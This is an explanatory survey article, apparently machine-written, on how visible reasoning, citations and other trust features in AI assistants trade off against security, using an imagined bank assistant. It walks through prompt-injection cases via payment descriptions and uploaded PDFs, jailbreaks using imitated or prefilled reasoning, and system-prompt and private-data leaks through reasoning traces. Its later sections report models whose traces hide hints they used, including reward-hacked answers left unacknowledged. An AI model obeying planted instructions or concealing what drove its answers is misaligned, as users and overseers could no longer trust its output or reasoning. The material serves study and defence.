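# Trust-building features and security in AI systems: the trade-off, output filtering and red teaming

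## Language models, prompt attacks and the two defences

A trust-building feature is a part of an AI system that gives users grounds to rely on it or a way to check it. Many chatbots and assistants now show the reasoning behind an answer, explain a decision, attach a confidence score, cite sources or remember earlier conversations. Some of these features also help attackers by disclosing how the system works or opening another path into it. They add to its attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can learn from the system or influence it. Companies usually respond by filtering the system's output and by red teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. How much such a feature weakens security, and how much of that security the two defences restore, depends a good deal on how language models handle text.

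### One stream of text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the end and repeats the process. All of the model's input has to be in that single sequence.

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service assistant into its app. When a customer types a question, the bank's software assembles one long document. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions to discuss only this customer's accounts, confirm before moving money, and use specified tools to look up payments and set up transfers. Next come the customer's message and any outside material needed to answer it, such as a list of transactions or an uploaded invoice. Between the parts, the software inserts role tags, which are short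 markers that label text as system, user or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these tags are meant to set priority: the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions.

The imaginary bank closely resembles a real one. In March 2026 the British bank Starling released an assistant that sets up savings pots and automatic transfers when a customer asks for them, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). The imaginary bank's assistant also lets customers read its reasoning.

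Nothing in the sequence forces the model to follow the tags. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model only predicts the next token and does not handle instructions and data separately. The post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, the model may do so.

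Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database can never read that text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C calls the comparison with SQL dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete cure.

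Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI trains its models to rank system instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything in tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which extra training on conflicts between ranks raised a small model's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one test of whether users could override a developer. The score stayed at 0.86 on another test, which set system instructions against the developer's. Labels and warnings in the prompt are also worth having, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they "do not create a hard security boundary".

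Ye and colleagues investigated why role tags work so poorly. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded each passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The probe's results on ordinary user messages placed inside tool tags showed that the models went by how the text sounded rather than by its tags. It gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from the user, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool.

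This misreading was associated with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file while it summarised a web page, the attack worked 2 per cent of the time when the agent registered the planted command least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent when it did so most strongly. Ye and colleagues varied only the command's framing, so the link is more than a coincidence, although the framing might also persuade a model in some other way. They studied four models of moderate size, and the largest commercial models could differ.

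There is also a theoretical argument that no amount of training will close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider any test that tries to tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate such a test can reach is

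½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It runs from 0, when they have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, which is very good separation, the best possible test still errs once in a hundred cases. From this, and from the fact that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one message, they conclude that such a model cannot guarantee that its refusals and tool permissions depend only on what untrusted text means.

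For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since the word "the" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. But the model's later, processed representations matter more in practice, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. The probe measurements make the assumption plausible. The theorem concerns guarantees and leaves open how rare failures could become. It also does not apply where something outside the model makes the decision. For example, if the bank's payment software blocks every transfer until the customer has pressed a confirm button, text in the stream cannot press that button.

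### What reasoning and tools add

Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem step by step in a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. The trace goes into the same stream under its own tag, and the model bases its answer on it. A customer who reads the trace in the bank's app can see why the assistant refused a refund, but so can someone trying to work out its rules. The security company Trend Micro found a secret from the system prompt in the visible trace of the model DeepSeek-R1.

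Attackers can also exploit the weight a model gives its own reasoning by imitating it. Ye and colleagues had a second model write imitation reasoning that argued for compliance, and added it to harmful requests. Success rates rose from 0–4 per cent to 17–52 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-5 models and to above 80 per cent on three others. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style of the model's own reasoning, average success dropped from 61 to 10 per cent.

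The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output, for instance by calling a function the model has selected, and feeds the result into the next prompt. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether £100 a month is a realistic amount to save. The model writes some reasoning and requests three months of transactions. The software fetches them and adds them to the text so far. The model then processes all of that text again and either requests something else or replies. Because each step includes everything that came before, a contaminated document remains in the model's input for the rest of the task.

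Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with a plain chatbot, which turns one input into one output and so gives a defender two places to watch. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can store a planted instruction and act on it weeks later, in a conversation about something else. Chu argues more generally that each design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface.

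Two real cases show how little access an attacker needs. The security company Blue41, testing the assistant of an unnamed European bank, sent €0.02 to a customer account and put instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and displayed a fake request to log in again inside the bank's own app. The bank already had guardrails, but they checked the text in isolation, where it looked like ordinary payment data. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that guardrails alone are not enough, but its account of the attack is first-hand. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar attack that the firm found at its own bank, where a payment reference or an uploaded PDF could carry code that compromised the session of a customer who asked the chatbot for the month's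 transactions. Both banks have since fixed the fault.

### Who attacks and who suffers

A prompt attack is text written to make a model serve an attacker's aim. Trend Micro divides it into a technique, such as role-play or encoded text, and an objective, such as stealing data or producing abusive content. This division is useful to defenders because techniques and objectives can be combined freely. A bank that learns to catch encoded requests, for example, is still exposed to other techniques for stealing its customers' data. Trend Micro lists "jailbreak" as both a technique and an objective, so the categories overlap.

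In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A customer might get the bank's assistant to explain how to launder money, which helps the customer but harms other people and the bank. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read for an innocent user. The sender of the €0.02, for example, never spoke to the assistant. NIST observes that the user is often the one harmed by indirect prompt injection.

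An attacker can try to extract secrets either as a user or as an outsider. A user may question the assistant until it discloses its system prompt, exposing a trade secret of the operator's or, worse, a password that someone left there. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60 per cent of system prompts for some combinations of model and data. An outsider can instead target the customer's own records by planting an instruction for the assistant to send them elsewhere.

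The right response to an attack depends on the attacker's position. Against a jailbreak, refusal is enough, because the request itself is the problem. Under injection, the user's request is harmless, and the model must ignore the planted instruction while still using the legitimate data around it to finish the task. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *PIPETTE* that training can teach agents to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious, which reduces successful attacks but leaves the user with nothing. For the bank, this would be another vulnerability, since anyone could disable a customer's assistant for two cents. *PIPETTE* therefore also measures how often the agent completes the user's task while under attack.

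The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the aim. The two figures can differ greatly when each task is attacked many times. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise an earlier study that declared one jailbreak method better than another by 89 per cent to 31, but had drawn 392 responses per request for the first and only one for the second.

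### Filtering and red teaming

An output filter is a safeguard outside the model's training that either withholds one kind of output entirely or blocks outputs based on their content. For example, the bank's app could withhold the reasoning trace from every reply, as Trend Micro recommends for chatbots. An attacker can't trick this filter into misjudging a trace, because it doesn't judge them, but every honest customer loses the trace too. Content filtering instead uses a classifier to judge each output and block those it classes as harmful. Customers keep most of the output, but the classifier can let a harmful reply through or block a harmless one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks. NIST cautions that detectors built on language models are open to attack themselves and may fail in the same places as the model they monitor. Neither kind of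 filter stops a planted instruction from reaching the model, and if the bank filters only the text that customers see, a transfer the assistant has already set up still goes through.

In red teaming, the bank's own staff, a hired firm or an automated attacker tries to make the assistant misbehave and records what goes wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues note that it has traditionally served as a kind of existence proof, since one successful attack shows that a weakness exists and no percentage is needed. The findings block no attacks until someone acts on them. The bank can remove a data field from the prompt, restrict a tool, or use adversarial training, which means retraining the model on attacks that worked so that it learns to resist them. Testers may use static attacks, written in advance, or adaptive ones, which they revise in response to the defence. NIST adds that an evaluation captures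 a model's weaknesses at one moment and can miss those that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. The two-cent payment was a red-teaming exercise. Blue41 and the bank discussed remedies, the bank put them in place, and the two checked together that the attack no longer worked.

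## Trust, trustworthiness and the claimed conflict with security

Trust is the user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A customer may trust the bank's assistant because it writes politely, and may distrust an assistant that never makes a mistake. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, also separates trust from reliance, which is what people do with an answer. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches reliability, so that the customer follows the assistant where it is usually right and checks its answers where it is often wrong.

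Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a change in how well the system does its job could change the user's trust. Someone who trusts a bank's assistant because of the bank's logo would trust a worse assistant just as much. If the assistant happens to be good, that trust is appropriate but not warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) explicitly allows for this possibility.

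Citations can make people trust a chatbot's answer more even when they are no evidence that it is true. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links taken at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the links on fewer than 10 per cent of the cited answers. When they checked a random link, the average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This doesn't prove that checking lowered anyone's trust, because sceptical people may be the ones who check.

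### The trade-off as an argument

The claim that trust-building features conflict with security rests on three premises:

1. The feature gives users better grounds for trust.
2. The feature gives attackers information or a channel to the model.
3. No practical design keeps the benefit to users and removes the benefit to attackers.

If all three hold, a developer must give up either some security or some of the users' ability to judge the system. The AI company Anthropic introduced visible reasoning for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the post *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). It gave trust as one reason for showing the reasoning, since this makes answers easier to understand and check, but also warned that malicious users might study the reasoning to build better jailbreaks.

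Premise 1 fails for a feature if people who have it are no better at telling good answers from bad than people who don't. Hiding the feature would then deprive users only of a feeling of assurance. The premise therefore has to be about better grounds for trust, not just more trust. For example, random citations increase trust, but users lose nothing of value when a developer removes them.

Premise 2 fails if equally skilled attackers, given the same number of tries, do no better with the feature than without it. The developer could then show the feature. A single working design would refute premise 3, though failed designs can never prove it. Premise 3 is about practical designs, so one that costs too much or blocks too many honest users would not refute it. These questions have to be settled separately for each feature, because a result about reasoning traces is weak evidence about memory.

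### Better judgement or more confidence

Two controlled studies separately measured how often users accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and an invented assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

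In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments both for and against it.

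| Feature added to the bare answer | Study | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | 67.2 → 78.2 | 78.2 → 82.8 |
| Sources | Kim and colleagues | 67.2 → 73.4 | 78.2 → 68.2 |
| Reasoning trace | Palod and colleagues | 60.4 → 75.0 | 54.2 → 54.0 |
| Reasoning summary | Palod and colleagues | 60.4 → 66.0 | 54.2 → 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | Palod and colleagues | 60.4 → 74.0 | 54.2 → 58.0 |
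| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | 60.4 → 67.7 | 54.2 → 46.9 |

Explanations and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources and two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the reasoning summary did the same slightly. The raw trace increased acceptance of right answers but made no difference to wrong ones. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract, where Palod and colleagues write that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness. The groups were also small, with each percentage based on about a hundred judgements, so differences of less than 13 or 14 points could easily be due to chance. Only the two largest gains on right answers are bigger than that, and only narrowly.

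Overall accuracy can make a merely persuasive feature look useful. Suppose the assistant is right in a share *r* of cases, and a feature raises acceptance of right answers by *a* and of wrong answers by *b*. The share of correct judgements then changes by

*r* × *a* − (1 − *r*) × *b*.

For the explanations in Kim and colleagues' study, *a* is 11.0 points and *b* is 4.6, so the change is positive whenever the assistant is right more than about 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, the gain is about 9 points. But a customer who accepted every answer from that assistant would be right 90 per cent of the time without judging anything. The wrong answers are the better test of premise 1. They also matter most for security, because an attacker can choose when the answer will be wrong, so the assistant's accuracy at other times doesn't protect a customer looking at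 a fake login request.

*HoT* (2025) reports the same pattern when the key facts in the reasoning are highlighted. Users decided nearly 25 per cent faster and recognised right answers more often (84 per cent against 79), but they recognised wrong answers less often.

Real sources did better than explanations, at least for participants who opened them. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Kim and colleagues also found that some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may be partly due to the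 particular questions.

Users often have information that an AI system lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to screen job candidates, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. Showing the AI's reasoning still raised agreement with it, from 77.3 per cent to 81.3 for a brief version and 81.7 for a long one. The extra rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. The reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people had no more information than the AI, so a higher starting point may explain part of the smaller gain,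 but it less easily explains the rise in agreement.

Confidence cues can mislead in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the model's uncertainty token by token made people agree with it more, with no sign that they became better at finding errors. People's trust in a model can also change separately from their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that linked each claim in an answer to evidence in research papers. The interface moderately lowered its 26 users' trust in the model (by 0.44 standard deviations) without a detectable change in how much they relied on it, though a study this small could miss a modest change.

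*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports more favourable results, with step-by-step explanations raising accuracy by 29 per cent and confidence by 25 per cent. The study had only 20 volunteers and one specialised task, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies.

### What a reasoning trace leaves out

A reasoning trace also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. How useful it is as a record depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can judge faithfulness from the trace alone, so researchers plant a known influence on the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

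In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic described such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at the answer. One hint reported that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another put the answer in invented metadata, and a third told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could use the answer or not. After checking that the models had used the hints, the researchers counted how often the traces mentioned them. The score is thus a conditional probability:

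P(the trace mentions the hint | the model used the hint).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 and 19 per cent respectively. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since the unfaithful traces were longer on average than the faithful ones. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems raised its acknowledgement rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

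Anthropic then rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings its reasoning traces mentioned using the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Anthropic's main reservation is that these questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On a harder task, the model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down what it used.

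Scores for newer models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the same six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. Model family and training method predicted the score better than size did. The low scores from 2025 are therefore not inherent to reasoning models, but the two studies can be compared only roughly, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall scores as much as 12.9 points apart. Young's sample leaves out the leading commercial models, whose makers generally show users a summary instead of the trace.

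One of Young's figures supports premise 1. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Even an incomplete trace can therefore contain much that the answer omits.

A reasoning trace may also be better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models and found that the answers changed to match. When asked why their answers had changed, the models did not disclose the influence in more than 90 per cent of replies concerning the most extreme snippets, and gave unrelated reasons instead.

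Even if a reasoning trace does not faithfully show how a model produced its answer, a user can treat the trace as an argument and check its steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people without assuming that the traces were faithful. They planted single errors in correct GPT-5 solutions and asked participants to find them. With plain step-by-step traces, participants found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7 per cent of the sound traces. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1 and 19.2 per cent.

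The errors in that study appeared in the text as wrong calculations or false premises. Missing steps are harder to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written moral judgement about a pictured situation, with its reasoning. When the reasoning contained a contradiction, 69.0 per cent reported an error, as did 66.3 per cent when it contained an invented detail. Only 39.4 per cent reported an error when a step was missing, and 15.5 per cent did so when the reasoning was sound. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change their stated trust, which correlated strongly with whether they agreed with the verdict (0.82).

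When a trace doesn't mention a hint, it leaves out a step, so the reply works well for errors in the reasoning but poorly for hidden influences. A customer who reads the bank assistant's trace may well notice that it added up three months of payments wrongly, but could easily miss that a line in an uploaded invoice decided the answer.

### Security as part of trustworthiness

Premise 1 therefore holds for real sources that people open, for plain traces when the reader can follow the steps, and probably for balanced arguments. It is weakest for fluent one-sided explanations. Even where it holds, "trust against security" is a misleading name for the conflict, because security is part of what makes a system trustworthy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts safety, robustness and privacy as dimensions of trustworthiness,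 alongside truthfulness and fairness.

The bank's assistant might show every step of its reasoning and still not deserve trust, because a stranger could use the text of a payment reference to make it show a customer a fake login page. The conflict is between two parts of trustworthiness, the customer's ability to check the assistant and the assistant's resistance to attack. If hiding the reasoning trace prevented thefts, customers would have more reason to rely on the assistant but less ability to confirm that themselves. They would have to depend on someone who could still see the trace, such as an auditor or a regulator.

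## What an attacker learns from visible reasoning

Hiding the bank assistant's reasoning trace can prevent thefts only if thieves gain something from seeing it, as premise 2 of the trade-off assumes. The trace might reveal secrets or harmful material that the answer omits, or show which rule led to a refusal. If outsiders can edit or imitate the reasoning, they might also use it to steer the model.

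### Secrets the answer leaves out

In a test in March 2025, Trend Micro found an API key, a code that one program uses to identify itself to another, in DeepSeek-R1's trace. The testers had put the key in the system prompt and told the model not to disclose it, then asked an ordinary question that did not mention the key. To answer it, the model worked out what request it would have to send to another program and wrote that request, including the key, in its trace. The key did not appear in the answer.

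Operators can prevent this leak by keeping secrets out of system prompts, as Trend Micro advises. But a bank's assistant cannot answer questions about an account without reading the account data. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants in this position by giving each model the profile of an invented user and asking whether to share one detail for a given task, such as the user's age for a restaurant booking. The instructions also told the models to write placeholders instead of personal data in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used them in about 1 per cent of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5 per cent. Depending on the model, 19 to 78 per cent of traces contained real personal data. In about three-quarters of the leaks examined by hand, the model had simply written down the detail it was asked about.

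When the researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models protected private data better in their answers (by 9.85 percentage points) but used it more often in their traces (by 12.35 points). In another experiment, software replaced the personal data in each finished trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average, this raised the answers' privacy score by 3.13 points but lowered their score for sharing the information the task required by 8.13 points.

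*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) comes closest to measuring what the visible trace itself reveals. The system prompt contained three invented records, one for the logged-in user and two for other people, and a rule that the assistant could share a record only with the person it described. The user tried to get someone else's data with short, ordinary requests, such as asking for it outright, asking the model to correct a wrong value, or asking for a translation. In 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Because the trace and the answer were compared within the same replies, these additional leaks are due entirely to showing the trace.

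Otroshi Shahreza also ran the models with reasoning switched off. For two of them, the results separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of showing it:

| Replies that leak protected data (%) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, answer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 55 | 42 | 65 |
| Apertus 8B | 69 | 79 | 87 |

Reasoning cut the share of Qwen3's answers that leaked data by 13 percentage points, but showing the trace leaked data in another 23 per cent of replies. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, reasoning raised the leak rate by 10 points and showing the trace raised it by another 8. Visible reasoning therefore made both models less safe overall, but a developer who looked only at the total would miss that Qwen3 was safer with a hidden trace than without reasoning. The comparison with reasoning off is a little rough, because the figures with reasoning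 on leave out replies whose reasoning ran past the length limit.

Leak rates varied widely among the other models. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked a record in its answers, but half of its replies did when the reasoning trace was included. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the rate for answers and traces combined was only 3 per cent. Adding an instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

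Premise 2 therefore holds for secrets in the model's input when the person reading the trace has no right to see them. Customers who see their own balance in the bank assistant's trace learn nothing they shouldn't. The trace is dangerous when the input also contains the operator's secrets or other people's records, or when an outsider obtains the trace.

Withholding the trace may not stop every leak. Green and colleagues found that reasoning appeared in the visible answer in an average of 5.55 per cent of outputs, because models sometimes began to reason again after they had answered. In 24.7 per cent of cases, a simple injected instruction to repeat the reasoning extracted at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt had missed. All of these models were open-weight, so the rates may not apply to commercial services with their own safeguards.

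### Clues to why the model refused

Trend Micro also used DeepSeek-R1's trace to study the model's refusals. After the model refused a request, the testers asked about its rules and saw in the trace that it rejected requests to impersonate people, with certain exceptions. They used those exceptions to design an attack that bypassed the rule.

Such clues could greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose a request succeeds only if ten yes/no conditions are all right at once, and the attacker can change each of them separately. If every failure looks the same, the attacker may have to try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and will need about 512 tries on average. If each failure instead comes with a trace that shows one wrong condition, the attacker can correct it and try again. At most ten corrections are necessary, so the attacker succeeds within 11 tries. For *n* conditions,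 the maximum falls from 2^*n* to *n* + 1.

The trace doesn't have to be very reliable for this to work. If only one failure in four produces a clue and the other traces contain nothing useful, an attacker who starts with all ten conditions wrong needs an average of 10 ÷ ¼ + 1 = 41 tries. One in four is about how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in Anthropic's experiments. False clues would slow the attacker more than missing ones, because the attacker would change conditions that were already right.

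How much the trace helps an attacker also depends on what the answer reveals. If the answer showed how many conditions were right, but not which ones, the attacker could change one condition at a time, watch the count and succeed within 11 tries even without the trace. The trace also adds nothing if the assistant fully explains its refusals. Real attackers start with some idea of what works, so a drop from 1,024 tries to 11 is an extreme case.

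There is some evidence that traces are a good guide to whether a model will refuse. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a test of two models on ten prompts that could draw toxic replies, with 50 traces sampled per prompt from each model. When the trace contained a decision to refuse, a risky answer followed in only 6 of 103 cases for one model and 9 of 301 for the other. When it didn't, a risky answer followed in 232 of 397 cases and 101 of 199. But an attacker can usually see a refusal without the trace. The trace is useful when it reveals the reason for the refusal, and that reason can be wrong or incomplete even if the stated decision is accurate. Trend Micro's success with R1 shows that the stated reasons can be good enough to exploit, though a single success doesn't show how many attempts the attacker saved by reading them.

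### Harmful material before a refusal

When a customer asks the bank's assistant how to launder money, a refusal in the answer does little good if the trace above it has already explained the methods. Zhou, Liu and colleagues looked for this problem in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1 and to a smaller model distilled from it, meaning trained on the stronger model's outputs, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the trace and the answer by the same criteria.

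On a set of jailbreak prompts, 33.2 per cent of R1's answers were safe, but only 18.9 per cent of its traces were. At least 14.3 per cent of replies therefore had harmful material in the trace but not in the answer. For the smaller model, 28.7 per cent of answers and 15.3 per cent of traces were safe. In one example, a user asked R1 how to break into the computer network of the United Nations. The model went through some general approaches in its trace, then noted that breaking in was illegal and refused.

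Some unsafe traces are less useful to an attacker than others. Zhou and colleagues describe a milder pattern in which the model identifies the problem early and searches for a safer way to help. Its trace may contain some general information related to the request, but nothing that directly serves the harmful purpose. Their safety rates count both this pattern and the more serious one as unsafe, so the 14.3 per cent does not measure how often an attacker would get useful information.

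The gap was much smaller for requests to help with cyberattacks, where 7.4 per cent of R1's answers and 4.8 per cent of its traces were safe. R1 gave harmful answers to most of these requests, so there were few refusals for its traces to undo. Visible reasoning could therefore weaken security more in a model that refuses reliably than in one that rarely refuses, unless the developer has also made the trace safe. *Chain of Risk* also scores both traces and answers, because a safe answer can follow an unsafe trace. Its evaluation is larger, covering 15 reasoning models and twenty safety principles.

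### Edited and imitated reasoning

Attackers can also write reasoning of their own. In *H-CoT*, a study led from Duke University, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disguised dangerous requests as educational ones and exploited the reasoning that models use to check whether a request is safe. The attack takes reasoning a model produced, alters it and puts it back into the request. According to a later revision of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the refusal rate fell from 98 per cent to below 2 per cent on models including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

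Visible reasoning gives this kind of attacker something to copy. The imitation experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that this matters, since most of the effect disappeared when the imitation lost the style of the model's own reasoning. But an attacker has to learn the style only once, and a different model can then write the imitation, so hiding the traces later does not undo what attackers have already learned.

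*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested how much injected reasoning contributes to an attack. Some companies let outside software write the beginning of a model's reply, which the model then continues. DeepSeek's interface also accepts text that the model treats as its own earlier reasoning. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to each of three models under six conditions. Some conditions added harmful reasoning written by an uncensored model, some began the reply with the opening words of a compliant answer, and some did both.

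On its own, the injected reasoning succeeded only 0 or 1 per cent of the time. Combined with a fixed opening, it raised success from 19 to 65 per cent on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78 to 99 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Success on Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1 per cent. Brůna and colleagues suggest that the reasoning failed on its own because it ended with a complete sentence, so the model could still begin a refusal. The model has much less room to refuse when it is continuing an unfinished sentence in which it has already agreed to help.

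Gemini's interface does not accept edited reasoning, so the researchers wrote fake reasoning into the start of the reply. Hiding the real trace did not prevent this. The attack requires permission to write in the model's part of the conversation, and a company can remove that permission while still showing the trace. OpenAI's interfaces ignore such text. Google's main interface for Gemini 3 rejected it, but a second one, offered for compatibility with software written for OpenAI, still accepted it during the tests. Claude's resistance suggests that a model can also learn to withstand the attack even when the interface accepts such text.

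Some systems keep earlier reasoning traces in the conversation, where the model reads them again, so old reasoning can become an input without an attacker writing it. Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record from the system after the first exchange, leaving it only in the earlier trace, and then asked the model what it had found. Among conversations where the first answer had withheld the record, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of it in 8 of 57, and Apertus 8B did so in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did.

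Users would want a model to really follow its written reasoning, but these attacks suggest that if it does, anyone who can influence that reasoning may find it easier to change the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, looked at a related question. They measured how far models depend on their reasoning by removing one sentence at a time. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that produce the same answer on their own. Their score is

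necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

so it is high when the model needs most of its steps and no single step is enough. On a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.6 per cent, which gives a score of 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored practically zero.

Across 11 models, those that scored higher for dependence on their reasoning also tended to be more sycophantic, giving in more readily to a user's mistaken view. The correlation was 0.53, but with so few models, chance alone would produce one this strong about one time in eleven (*p* = 0.09). The sample left out o4-mini, which had the highest score, because there was too little data on its sycophancy. The two qualities don't have to go together, since Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning depended more on its reasoning than DeepSeek-R1 did (0.71 against 0.62) but was less sycophantic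 (8.2 per cent against 21.6).

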